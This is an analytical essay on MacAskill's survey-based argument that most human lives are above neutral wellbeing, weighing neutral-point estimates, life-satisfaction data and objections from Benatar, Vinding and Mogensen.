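# MacAskill's argument that most people's lives are above neutral wellbeing

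## The argument and the surveys MacAskill cites

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is one of the main moral tasks of the present. One way to act on that view is to reduce the risk of human extinction, but this may do little good, or even harm, if future people have lives that are bad for them. In chapter 9, MacAskill asks whether the future will be good or bad. As part of his answer, he argues from surveys that most people alive now have lives containing more good than bad, and that the bad outweighs the good in only about one life in ten.

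MacAskill explained the connection with extinction in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he helped found. He said people can influence the long-term future by making civilisation last longer or by making it better while it lasts. Making it last longer lets more people exist rather than improving any future person's life. MacAskill thinks that creating a very good life is a gain, just as creating a life of extreme suffering would be a harm. Even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, he estimates that there will be about a thousand future people for every person alive today, so it matters a great deal whether their lives are good.

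Philosophical pessimists have long denied that most people's lives are above neutral wellbeing. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, held that it would be better for us not to exist. David Benatar, a contemporary philosopher, argues that coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist. *The Varieties of Pessimism*, a chapter on Friedrich Nietzsche's response to the tradition, lists four pessimist claims: that history contains no significant progress, that ours is the worst world that could viably exist, that genuine happiness is impossible, and that life is not worth living. The surveys MacAskill cites bear mainly on the last of these. Most lives could fail to be worth living even in a society that made steady progress.

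Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who did most to found modern population ethics, raised much the same question in 2011, at the end of the last book he published in his lifetime. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls Parfit's discussion brief and inconclusive. Parfit leaned towards thinking that the good would outweigh the bad, but wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good, which Mogensen notes is well short of saying that they will. MacAskill wants a firmer answer and starts by looking for evidence about the present.

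### Wellbeing and the neutral point

A person's wellbeing is how good their life, or a stretch of it, is for them. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies how to raise happiness, defines it as what is good for someone in itself. This definition excludes wealth, which is useful only for what it brings. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists of. Hedonists say it depends only on good and bad feelings. Desire theorists say it depends on whether people get what they want. Others defend a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

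The neutral point is the level of wellbeing at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Philosophers often treat it as equal in value to non-existence. For a hedonist, lifetime wellbeing is the sum of a life's good feelings minus the sum of its bad ones, each weighted by strength and duration, and the neutral point is where the two sums are equal. A life below neutral contains more bad than good but may still include many happy days, and a life just above neutral may be a hard one.

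Whether a life is worth starting, whether it is worth continuing, and whether it holds more happiness than suffering are three different questions that are easily confused. A life is worth starting if, for the person's own sake, it is better that they exist than that they never had. Whether it is worth continuing depends only on what is left of it. A man who has had thirty terrible years and expects ten decent ones has good reason to go on, though his life as a whole may end up below neutral. Conversely, a woman whose long and happy life is far above neutral overall may have no reason, for her own sake, to go on if she is in great pain at the end of it. People also cling to life out of fear or for their children's sake. The balance of happiness and suffering concerns feelings alone, and it settles whether the life was worth starting only if hedonism is true and equal amounts of happiness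 and suffering cancel out.

Writers define a negative life differently. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill describes it as a life with more suffering than happiness. Vasco Grilo's *Global life satisfaction distribution*, which applies MacAskill's figures to the world population, defines it as a life where the person would rather not have been born, leaving aside their effects on others. Both definitions are reasonable, but a life that is negative under one is not necessarily negative under the other. None of MacAskill's surveys includes a question about whether respondents' lives are worth continuing.

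### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Researchers can use surveys to find out roughly where the neutral point lies.
2. Most people are above it.
3. So human lives, taken together, are good.
4. The future will probably be at least as good as the present.
5. So human survival is worth securing.

The third step doesn't follow from the second alone, because counting the people above and below neutral doesn't measure how far above or below they are. If ninety people have a wellbeing of +1 and ten have a wellbeing of −11, nine in ten are above neutral but the total is −20. To get from a claim about "most" people to one about people "taken together", MacAskill also needs the bad lives to be very few, or to be not much worse than the good lives are good.

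Adding a life that is above neutral may also not make the world better. MacAskill says in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future that, given how uncertain we are about ethics, we should follow something close to a critical-level view, on which adding a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some level set above neutral. From this he concludes that the existence of most wild animals is a bad thing, even if their lives are slightly good for them. He does not apply the same test to the people in his surveys, and the argument above covers only human beings.

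### Life satisfaction

MacAskill's first line of evidence comes from surveys of life satisfaction, in which people rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. The best-known version is the Cantril ladder. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say which step they stand on now. The polling company Gallup puts this question to people in more than 150 countries. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022), a paper by a critic of MacAskill's conclusion, gives the world average as 5.3 in the polls from 2005 to mid-2011 and 5.4 in those from 2023 to 2025.

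The ladder has a top and a bottom but no marked neutral point, so an average of 5.4 cannot be compared with neutral until someone decides where neutral falls. Contestabile treats the midpoint, 5, as a rough boundary between good and bad lives. MacAskill rejects this reading, arguing that a score below 5 need not mean that suffering dominates. In Grilo's reconstruction of the world distribution, 40 percent of people score below 4.41 and half score below 5.22, so placing neutral at 5 would put between 40 and 50 percent of humanity below it.

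MacAskill also acknowledges that people judge their lives partly by comparing themselves with those around them, which psychologists call the reference group effect. A score of 6 may therefore represent a different quality of life in different countries. He concludes that life satisfaction scores mainly show who is better off than whom, and provide little information about anyone's absolute level of wellbeing.

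MacAskill used two small studies to place the neutral point directly. Redfern and colleagues, in a 2019 study for the research organisation IDinsight, surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya, who put neutral at 0.6. Peasgood and colleagues surveyed people in Britain, whose answers put it between 1 and 2. About 5 percent of the world population answer 0 or 1, and a further 5 percent answer 2. On the British figure, therefore, 5 to 10 percent of people live below neutral, depending on whether you count those who answer 2. On the figure from Ghana and Kenya, only those who answer 0 would fall below neutral, so the share would be less than 5 percent.

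Grilo reached a similar result by a different calculation. He multiplied 1.5, the midpoint of the British range, by 0.6 and took the square root, which gave a neutral point of 0.949. He then generated a smooth distribution of scores for 142 countries, which have 95 percent of the world's people, and found that 6.37 percent of those people fell below that point. The decimals don't indicate how precise the result is. Grilo's calculation confirms MacAskill's arithmetic, but it uses the same two neutral points without testing them.

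In an endnote, MacAskill describes problems with the British study, which had 70 participants. The researchers also interviewed ten people at length and found that some participants had misunderstood the question. About half of the respondents gave answers implying that no life is below neutral, or at least that every step of the ladder is above it. A significant minority gave answers implying that life on the bottom step is infinitely bad. It is hard to see what a single neutral point would represent when the answers are so far apart. MacAskill calls it "a big if" whether the British result can be taken at face value, and he wants more research before anyone draws firm conclusions about the proportion of lives below neutral.

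MacAskill also deserves credit for leaving out a set of figures that seem to support his second premise. Diener and colleagues (2018) reported that 74 percent of respondents had felt more positive than negative feelings the day before, and that only 18 percent had felt more negative ones. The researchers asked two questions about good feelings (whether people smiled or laughed, and whether they felt much enjoyment) and four about bad ones (worry, sadness, depression and anger), then compared the average number of yeses. They did not account for how strong the feelings were, so a laugh at breakfast could count for as much as a day of depression, or more. MacAskill therefore considers surveys of this type particularly unhelpful.

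### The skip study

The second line of evidence does not use the ladder. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues contacted people at random moments of the day and asked what they were doing and whether they would jump forward in time to the end of it, if they could do so without bad consequences. The activity would still get done, so a person making tea would jump straight to drinking it. The idea is that people will keep an experience they find worth having and skip one they would rather not have.

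*40% of the average life isn’t worth living*, a blog post that reports MacAskill's account of the study from a newsletter, says that the 8,500 people in the sample chose to skip about 40 percent of their waking time on average. The blogger works out that an American adult would skip some six and a half hours a day, or 23 years between the age of 20 and death. Even if every skipped hour is worse than nothing, it does not follow that 40 percent of people have bad lives, or that the average life is only slightly good.

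Judging a whole life requires knowing how bad the skipped hours are and how good the others are. Suppose someone would skip 40 percent of their waking hours and keep 60 percent. The skipped hours outweigh the rest only if an average skipped hour is more than one and a half times as bad as an average kept hour is good, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Killingsworth and colleagues compared the experiences people would skip with those they would keep, and found that the bad outweighed the good for about 12 percent of people. Concluding that these people's lives are negative overall requires a further inference, because the researchers sampled moments from a limited period of adulthood and not from childhood or old age.

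MacAskill considers an objection to the whole method. People may skip an hour because they are impatient for the next one, not because the hour is bad. His example is a passenger who enjoys the drive to a theme park but still wants to skip it because the park will be more fun. MacAskill thinks this choice is natural but irrational, because the passenger will get to the park anyway and would only lose a pleasant hour of conscious life by skipping the drive.

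He gives two reasons for thinking that impatience does not explain the results. First, in a smaller study, the researchers asked people to look back over a day and say which parts they would have preferred to skip. People can't be impatient for something that is already over, yet they skipped a similar share of their time. Second, if people skipped only because the next experience was better than the present one, happy and unhappy people would skip about equally often, since everyone's day has better and worse parts. But the happier people were, the less they wanted to skip.

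The first reply is stronger. The second shows that impatience isn't the whole explanation, but it could still add a little to everybody's total. Any such effect would support MacAskill's conclusion, because people would be skipping hours that were good for them. The true share of bad time would then be lower than 40 percent, and the true share of people with negative lives would probably be lower than 12 percent. An error in the opposite direction would weaken his case. Some people may refuse to skip a miserable hour because they dislike losing any part of their life, and the method would then count that hour as worth having.

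The larger worry is that outsiders cannot examine the data. The endnotes to What We Owe The Future date the study to 2020 and cite Killingsworth's private correspondence as the source of the reply about happy and unhappy people. The study was still unpublished when the book came out in 2022, and no published version seems to have appeared by December 2026. Until one does, readers have to rely largely on MacAskill for the 12 percent figure and the weighting of good and bad experiences that produced it.

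### The commissioned survey

For his third line of evidence, MacAskill commissioned a survey from the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues that asked people directly whether their lives contained more happiness than suffering. In the United States, 40 percent of respondents said their lives contained more happiness, 44 percent said the two were about even, and 16 percent said there was more suffering. Nine percent wished they had never been born. A survey in India gave similar results.

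MacAskill uses these answers to support the claim that few people live below neutral, and they do support it, since only 16 percent of the Americans reported more suffering than happiness. But they do not show that most people are above neutral, because only 40 percent reported more happiness than suffering. For a hedonist, the 44 percent who called it even are exactly at neutral. Perhaps many of them chose the middle answer because they had never tried to add up their lives, and would lean one way or the other if pressed. Of the 56 percent who did take a side, 71 percent reported more happiness. Applying that figure to everyone assumes that the undecided would split the same way, and we can't tell from the answers whether they would.

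Of the American respondents, 16 percent thought their lives held more suffering than happiness and 9 percent wished they had never been born, so at least 7 percent held the first view but not the second. These people may value things other than feelings, such as their children or their work, in which case the 16 percent figure overstates the number of lives below neutral. Or they may find it hard to wish themselves out of existence whatever they feel, in which case the 9 percent figure understates it.

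### The 10 percent estimate

Based on this evidence, MacAskill "would tentatively suggest" that around 10 percent of the world's people have lives below neutral wellbeing. That is roughly 775 million people, using the world population figure in his book.

The number fits the results well enough, which are 5 to 10 percent from the ladder, 12 percent from the skip study, and 9 or 16 percent from the American survey, depending on the question. The agreement is less impressive because the studies measured different things. On the ladder, people compare their lives with the best and worst they can imagine. In the skip study they make choices about single experiences, and in the American survey they judge their feelings over a lifetime or whether it was good to have been born. Only the ladder scores come from the whole world, and MacAskill had to rely on the neutral points from Britain, Ghana and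 Kenya to turn them into a count of bad lives.

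## Whether surveys can locate the neutral point

MacAskill's count of bad lives on the ladder depends on two neutral points, which came from about 150 people in Britain, Ghana and Kenya. Other researchers' estimates vary widely. Dupret and Plant (2026) collected eight estimates for the Happier Lives Institute in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*. Two come from MacAskill's sources, two from a pilot survey by the institute, two from unpublished surveys by Moss at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and two from a forthcoming survey by Jamison and colleagues. All eight are on a scale from 0 to 10 or were converted to one.

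| Question | Neutral point | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| At what step of the ladder is life worse than dying? | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| At what life satisfaction would your life stop being worth living? | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| How much length of life would you trade for quality of life? | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Which policies to save people from dying are better? | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
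| At what level would you prefer being alive to being dead? | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
| Which policies to save people from non-existence are better? | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Where do satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance? | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

The average estimate of the neutral point is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. Neither figure is very reliable. Jamison and colleagues supplied 88 percent of the answers behind the weighted average, so it mostly reflects their result. The unweighted average combines six estimates below 3 with two above 5, and would be 1.87 without those two. Dupret and Plant advise analysts to show how their results change with the neutral point. They also discourage relying on the British figure of 2, which the UK Treasury cites in its guidance although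 the study is not publicly available.

### How the wording changes the answer

The institute's pilot shows the cause of the disagreement most clearly. For *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (2023), Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues recruited 128 people in Britain through an online platform and asked them to imagine being "just as satisfied as you were dissatisfied" with life overall, then to place themselves on a scale from 0 (extremely dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely satisfied). The answers averaged 5.30, and 69.5 percent chose exactly 5.

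They also asked 79 of these people at what level of life satisfaction their life would "cease being worth living for you", disregarding any effects on others. The average answer was 1.26. Almost half chose 0, and another fifth chose 1. The scale was the same and the respondents overlapped, so differences between countries can't explain the four-point gap. The order of the questions made no significant difference. Moss's two estimates are almost as far apart, perhaps because a life can be better than death and still fall short of what people consider acceptable.

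Both of the pilot's averages are hard to interpret. None of the 128 respondents rated their own life at 0 or 1, so those who put the threshold there were judging a condition they did not report being in. The median respondent took 12.5 seconds to answer. Someone who thinks only the very worst life is not worth living would answer 0, but so might someone who thinks every life is worth living, because the scale goes no lower. Samuelsson and colleagues acknowledge that, for the question that averaged 5.30, people may have picked the midpoint because it looked like the correct answer.

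### The share of lives below neutral

The share of people whose life ratings fall below neutral depends on where the neutral point is set. *The Inequality of Wellbeing*, a chapter in a book on the science of wellbeing, reports the worldwide distribution of ladder answers in Gallup's polls from 2015 to 2017. Among adults, 3.1 percent answered 0, 3.1 percent answered 1, 5.6 percent answered 2, 9.4 percent answered 3, 11.3 percent answered 4 and 25.3 percent answered 5. About 42 percent gave higher answers.

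| Neutral point | Answers below it | Share of adults below neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 0 and 1 | 6.2% |
| 2.82 | 0 to 2 | 11.8% |
| 5.30 | 0 to 5 | 57.8% |

The share of bad lives rises from about 5 percent to more than half as the assumed neutral point moves up the scale, although nobody's rating has changed. MacAskill's estimate of 10 percent is close to the middle row. Even quite large errors in placing the neutral point in that region would make little difference, because people answer in whole numbers and any neutral point between 2 and 3 gives the same 11.8 percent. The largest jump comes at 5, because a quarter of the world's people give that rating.

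Since most people in the pilot answered exactly 5, it may be fairer to put neutral at 5 than at 5.30. Then 32.5 percent of adults are below neutral, 25.3 percent are at it and about 42 percent are above it. On this reading, more people have good lives than bad ones, but MacAskill's second premise, that most people are above neutral, is still false.

The ratings are about ten years old. The World Happiness Report (2019) mentions that its earlier editions charted the worldwide distribution. The current rankings use national averages. More recent answers would probably give similar results. The Happier Lives Institute's *6 lessons about world happiness from the World Happiness Report* puts the world average at 5.3 in 2024, the same as before the pandemic. Gallup describes more than a decade of steady improvement, but its figure is for the median country, so Iceland counts as much as India.

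### What the neutral point should measure

The choice between the pilot's two questions depends partly on what wellbeing is. For a hedonist, the natural zero is the middle of a happiness scale, where a person is neither happy nor unhappy. If wellbeing is instead a person's own judgement of their life, Dupret and Plant think people have more room to set their own zero. Someone might be more dissatisfied than satisfied and still judge their life worth having.

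If people do set their own zero, researchers counting bad lives would need to compare each person's rating with that person's own threshold, not with the average threshold. A woman who rates her life at 3 and puts her threshold at 4 is below neutral by her own standard, even if the average threshold is 1.26.

Dupret and Plant also consider the two obvious places to put neutral on a life satisfaction scale. If it is at 0, no life can be bad, not even one of constant agony. If it is at 5, a large number of people are below neutral, and extending their lives would count as harming them. Dupret and Plant suggest that 5 is therefore too high. A charity that saves lives may reasonably worry about this, but MacAskill cannot use that worry to argue that most people are above neutral, because rejecting a neutral point for putting too many people below it assumes his conclusion.

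The high and low estimates may be reconcilable. Dupret and Plant suggest that people who put neutral at 2 on a life satisfaction scale may think their happiness and unhappiness would balance at that level. A hedonist could then accept the low figure. None of the eight surveys tested this, and MacAskill's American survey counts against it, because 60 percent of respondents said that their lives held at least as much suffering as happiness. If the suggestion were right, about 60 percent of Americans would have a life satisfaction of 2 or lower, and the national average could not exceed 5.2 even if everyone else answered 10. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, put the American average at 6.8. This objection is weaker if many of those who said the two were equal had no firm view.

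Helliwell and colleagues, however, report that positive emotions are more than twice as frequent as negative ones worldwide, so a person near the world average of 5.3 may well have more good feelings than bad. But they count laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting against worry, sadness and anger without accounting for intensity, and they don't include physical pain. MacAskill left out an earlier set of figures for much the same reason.

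### Why people may prefer a bad life to none

Most of the low estimates come from questions about whether life is better than death or non-existence, so a parent who feels obliged to stay alive for a child may give a low answer. Samuelsson and colleagues told respondents to disregard effects on others, but they doubt that everyone managed it. Their question also did not say how long the low satisfaction would last, so a hopeful respondent could have imagined a bad year followed by a recovery. They tried a version that specified "for the rest of your life", but only 49 people answered it, too few for a useful result. Other respondents may have felt that it is wrong to say a life is not worth living.

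Fear of death could have the same effect, and some philosophers think it has a rational basis. *Why would very bad lives be worth continuing?* (Sušnik, 2020) explains that for Benatar, death is bad partly because it annihilates the person, apart from anything else it takes from them. If so, someone might have reason to avoid death even when the rest of their life will contain more bad than good. A threshold based on their preference for living would then fall below the point where good and bad balance.

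Hope, duty and fear all push estimates of the neutral point down, which makes bad lives look rarer than they are. The survey by Jamison and colleagues gives some idea of the size of this effect. When they asked about saving people from non-existence instead of from dying, the neutral point rose only from 2.39 to 2.54. The questions were also about policies rather than the respondent's own death, which leaves less room for personal fear or family duties. This somewhat supports a neutral point well below 5, though respondents may not have seen much difference between dying and non-existence.

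Surveys can therefore help with MacAskill's first premise only after someone has defined the neutral point. If it is the level below which people would rather not live, the evidence favours a figure below 3. If it is the level at which the good and bad in a life balance, there is much less evidence, and a figure near 5 remains possible.

### Whether people overrate their lives

Even with the right neutral point, a count of bad lives will be wrong if people misjudge how well they are doing. Benatar argues in his essay *No life is good* that they do, because they remember good experiences better than bad ones, expect too much of the future and mostly believe that their lives are better than average. He adds that people forget how much time they spend tired, hungry, bored or uncomfortable, and tend to overlook hardships that everybody shares. Benatar grants that this doesn't prove that lives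 are bad, since people could overrate lives that are still good.

In *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, Landau (2021) replies that the psychologists who study these illusions generally find them mild. People are too optimistic about their chances of finding a well-paid job or avoiding a cold, but their expectations still bear some relation to the facts. He concludes that someone who calls their life excellent probably has a good or very good one. Landau has an easier task than MacAskill, because a single good life refutes Benatar's claim that no life is good, while MacAskill needs most lives to be good.

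Suppose that neutral is at 2.82 in the Gallup distribution and everyone overrates their life by one point. The people who answered 3 then belong at 2, and the share below neutral rises from 11.8 to 21.2 percent. If everyone overrates their life by two points, the share is 32.5 percent, and it passes half only with an error of three points. A small error could roughly double MacAskill's estimate of bad lives, but it would not overturn his claim that most people's lives are above neutral unless neutral were higher than 2.82.

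Benatar raises a different problem, which is that people adapt to misfortune. He cites research in which people who became paraplegic returned to roughly their earlier level of happiness after about a year, and he takes this as a sign that they no longer judge their lives accurately. Landau points out that later studies gave mixed results, with many people adapting only in part or not at all. But even people who adapt completely need not be misjudging their lives. If a man feels as happy as he did before his accident, then according to hedonism his life is going as well as before, and he is right to say so.

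Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, quotes the philosopher David Velleman, who says a person's judgement of their life is partly self-fulfilling because liking something can make it good for them. Marsh mentions the Beatles' original drummer, who lost his place before the band became famous and later said he was glad to have lost it. If he came to love the life he had, his gladness was one of the good things in it, even though many people would suspect him of deceiving himself.

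Marsh does not think this settles the matter. He assumes that wellbeing is partly objective, so a contented slave can still be badly off and adaptation can hide real losses. He also takes seriously the possibility that many people are poor judges of their own lives. Selective memory is a problem even for hedonists, because a miserable afternoon was bad even if no one remembers it. The skip study avoided that error by asking people about their experiences as they happened.

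Benatar also thinks that people judge their lives by too low a standard. Compared with a being who knows everything and lives for a thousand years in full vigour, even the luckiest human does badly. Landau answers that by the same reasoning Warren Buffett is poor, since he is much closer to owning nothing than to owning everything. We cannot tell whether a life contains more good than bad from how far it falls short of perfection. Sušnik adds that Benatar applies his standard inconsistently. Benatar says that some very bad lives are worth continuing, but it is hard to see why any would be if he judged that question against perfection too.

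### Neighbours and other countries

Comparison with neighbours affects how people rate their lives, but it does not fully determine the ratings. If it did, the ratings would reveal almost nothing about how good those lives were, and national averages would all be similar, since every country has people who are doing better and worse than those around them. But Helliwell and colleagues report averages from 7.8 in Finland to 1.4 in Afghanistan, and *The Inequality of Wellbeing* attributes 22 percent of the worldwide variance in ratings to differences between countries. Landau gives the example of an epidemic that leaves everyone in pain. People would probably rate their lives lower, although nobody had fallen behind their neighbours.

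Some of the differences between countries may still come from how people use the scale. Samuelsson and colleagues asked respondents what 0 meant. About 48 percent took it as the least satisfied any human could be, and 34 percent as the least satisfied they personally could become. A score of 2 is presumably worse on the first reading than on the second. If people within one British sample read the scale differently, translation and local custom could make the problem larger elsewhere.

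*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares answers across three large surveys and finds odd patterns. In one of the surveys, people in 22 countries answered both the ladder question and a life satisfaction question. Egypt ranked near the bottom on the ladder and near the top on life satisfaction, and 14 percent of Egyptians answered 5 to one question and 10 to the other. MacAskill's method would count people on step 0 of the ladder as having bad lives. Among those people in Tanzania, the most common life satisfaction score was also 0, but nearly half as many gave a 10.

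In the same analysis, unemployment, marriage, income and other circumstances had similar links to both kinds of rating, and only one of 330 comparisons showed a strong conflict. This offers some reassurance that the ratings track something real about people's lives, but it helps mainly with finding out what makes lives better or worse. Counting lives below neutral requires the level of each answer to be right, and the levels differ between surveys. Careless answers could inflate the count as well as hide bad lives. If few people truly belong at the bottom of the scale, random answers will move more people into that group than out of it.

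### The people surveys miss

Gallup interviews about 1,000 people aged 15 or older each year in a typical country. War and repression also keep interviewers out of some of the places where life is worst. The Happier Lives Institute had no data for Sudan after 2014 or for Syria after 2015, and neither country appears in the 2026 ranking. Together they have about 1 percent of the world's people, so even if everyone there were below neutral, the worldwide share of people below neutral would rise by about one percentage point.

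Children are a much larger gap in the surveys, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15. The nearest evidence is from 15-year-olds, and *The Inequality of Wellbeing* reports that their life satisfaction averaged 7.0 in 2018. That is well above the world average for adults, but most of the countries surveyed were fairly rich, and a 15-year-old's answer is a poor substitute for a small child's.

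The surveys also record only where people stand on the ladder now. Benatar notes that the worst parts of a life often come near its end. A man who answers 7 at forty may spend his last years in pain. Someone else may answer 1 in the month after a bereavement and have decades of good life before and after it. Even a perfectly accurate survey with an agreed neutral point would therefore show only how many people are doing badly now, and the number whose lives are bad as a whole could be higher or lower.

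## Whether good lives outweigh bad ones

MacAskill estimates that nine people in ten live above neutral. Even if he is right, the bad lives could outweigh the good ones if they are bad enough. Total wellbeing is positive only if the average bad life is less than nine times as far below neutral as the average good life is above it.

The ladder surveys don't show how bad the worst lives are. If every step of the ladder is worth the same, a world average of 5.3 and a neutral point of 2.82 put the average person about two and a half steps above neutral, so total wellbeing is positive. But on that scale a life can be at most 2.82 steps below neutral and up to 7.18 steps above it. Someone who is miserable and someone in constant agony may both answer 0. Adding up ladder scores therefore assumes that no life is as bad as the best lives are good, which is part of what MacAskill needs to show.

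### The total view and critical levels

Adding up wellbeing also assumes a position in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. On the total view, an outcome with more total wellbeing is better, so every life above neutral improves the world. This view leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

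A critical level above neutral can block that conclusion, because lives barely worth living then fall below that level. But it also implies that adding a person whose life is slightly good for them makes the world worse. The end notes to What We Owe The Future mention a milder version, on which adding such a life makes the world neither better nor worse, but MacAskill sets it aside to keep the discussion manageable.

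In his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) explains that MacAskill argues for the total view but adopts a "low but positive critical level". If each life counts by how far it is above or below the critical level, the total for ninety people at +2 and ten at −5 depends on where that level is set, even though nobody's wellbeing changes.

| Critical level | Ninety people at +2 | Ten people at −5 | Total |
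|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | +180 | −50 | +130 |
| 1 | +90 | −60 | +30 |
| 2 | 0 | −70 | −70 |

The total reaches zero at a critical level of 1.3, which is the average wellbeing of the hundred people. In general, a population improves the world on this view only if its average wellbeing is above the critical level. Plant considers a view with a low critical level practically identical to the total view. That is true if the average life is far above neutral. If the average life is only slightly above neutral, even a low critical level could make the total negative.

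### Absent pleasure and absent pain

Benatar objects to weighing good lives against bad ones at all. He compares a person existing with that person never having existed. If the person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses out on it. Never existing therefore spares a person something bad without depriving them of anything. Benatar accepts that even a wonderful life with a single pinprick of pain in it would have been better not started. Survey results can't refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on how many people are above neutral.

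Many philosophers hold a weaker view, the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. On this view, creating the hundred people in the table would have a value of −50, because only the ten bad lives count.

MacAskill rejects the Asymmetry. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a ten-year life of extreme suffering, which clearly should not be created. He then says it would be a loss if nobody got to live a life in which every day is as good as the best day you have ever had. In the book he goes further and writes that any argument against creating a life of suffering would also be a good argument for creating a flourishing one.

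The philosopher Magnus Vinding objects that this is far too strong. Someone may think that suffering should be prevented wherever it occurs, but that a lack of pleasure is a problem only for people who exist. Others think that happiness is freedom from craving and discomfort, which would make a miserable life worse than nonexistence but a happy life no better. MacAskill also asks readers to picture some happy children and consider whether their existence makes the world better. Vinding points out that the children already exist, so readers may only be agreeing that their lives should continue to go well.

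Vinding is right that an argument can support one half of MacAskill's symmetry without the other. But Benatar still has to explain why an absence of pain can be good without being good for anyone, when an absence of pleasure can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The Asymmetry is also easier to believe about duties than about outcomes. Most people would deny that a couple has a duty to have a happy child, but they can still think the world is better with the child in it.

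### Whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering

Even if creating happy lives is good, it may not make up for creating miserable ones. Vinding complains that MacAskill never asks whether it does in his chapter on population ethics. MacAskill discusses the Repugnant Conclusion there at length, but it compares excellent lives with barely good ones, and neither population needs to include anyone with a bad life. Vinding would prefer to discuss the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of hellish ones. According to Vinding, MacAskill has called this the strongest objection to his favoured view.

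In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks whether very happy lives for 99.999999 percent of a population could justify lives of extreme suffering for the rest. He is considering a vast future population, but in today's population of eight billion, the rest would be eighty people. On the total view, eighty terrible lives hardly affect the sum of wellbeing. Vinding holds that everyone else's happiness does not justify those eighty lives. He does not deny that happiness is good, but he denies that it can justify adding to the total amount of extreme suffering.

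A less absolute suffering-focused view gives suffering more weight than happiness. In the earlier example, the total is still +30 if the lives of the ten people at −5 count three times, but it falls to −20 if they count four times. A moderate suffering-focused view may therefore agree with MacAskill that human lives are good overall.

Giving suffering extra weight can also change which lives count as bad. If good and bad hours are equally intense, someone who would skip 40 percent of their waking time, the average in the skip study, is above neutral when suffering and happiness have equal weight, but only at neutral when suffering counts one and a half times as much.

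### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument that some lives are so bad that no number of happy lives could make up for even one of them. He does not endorse this conclusion, but he derives it from two claims that many people find plausible:

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just below neutral.
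- Enough lives below neutral can outweigh any number of good lives, even if each of the bad lives is only slightly bad.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent with each other, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

The argument starts from the claim that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad lives, which contradicts that claim. The same reasoning applies to any other number in place of a million, so one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. However many blissful lives are added to the world, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly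 bad lives, so it outweighs the blissful lives too.

If this is right and at least one person alive has such a life, human lives taken together are not good, no matter how good the other eight billion are. Someone could reply that nobody's life is that bad, but MacAskill's surveys can't confirm this because the ladder scale has no step below 0.

Mogensen thinks giving up the background assumptions does little to weaken the argument. Even if we can't rank every pair of populations, it still follows that adding blissful lives along with a single tortured one never improves the world. To resist this conclusion, a defender of MacAskill has to reject one of the two main claims.

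The total view implies that enough lives just below neutral would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony, which many philosophers find very hard to believe. The alternative is that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. A theory can allow this by giving each life one score for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial goods, which is used only to break ties. Either view preserves the claim that human lives are good overall, and MacAskill's argument depends on one of them, but both are controversial.

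Other philosophers have tried to support the same conclusion with Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child. Readers tend to sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are objecting to how the city uses the child, not judging that her suffering outweighs everyone's happiness. He doesn't have the same reaction when he imagines that the child is in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, even if rescuing her would destroy that happiness.

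### Trade-offs within a life and between lives

People often accept pain for the sake of something good. Women who have been through a difficult labour choose to have another child, and climbers return to the mountains after bad falls. If no amount of happiness could make up for severe suffering, they would be making a mistake. A woman who spent one agonising month in hospital and seventy good years outside it would also be mistaken to be glad she had lived. Telling her that her life was not worth starting would mean overruling her in the name of her own good. This is a serious objection to the most absolute suffering-focused views.

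But people judge differently while they are in agony. An injured climber may wish in his worst hours that he had never been born, then change his mind months later when the memory has faded. The later judgement isn't necessarily more accurate, because he may no longer grasp how bad the pain was. Ordinary trade-offs are therefore better evidence about moderate pain, which people can remember and compare with pleasure, than about the extreme suffering that worries Vinding.

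Moving from one life to many raises a further difficulty. The climber gets the pleasure as well as the pain, but when ninety people are happy and ten are wretched, the ten get nothing in return. What We Owe The Future opens by asking readers to imagine living through every human life in turn. This makes it natural to add lives together, because one imagined person has all the good and bad experiences, though no real person does.

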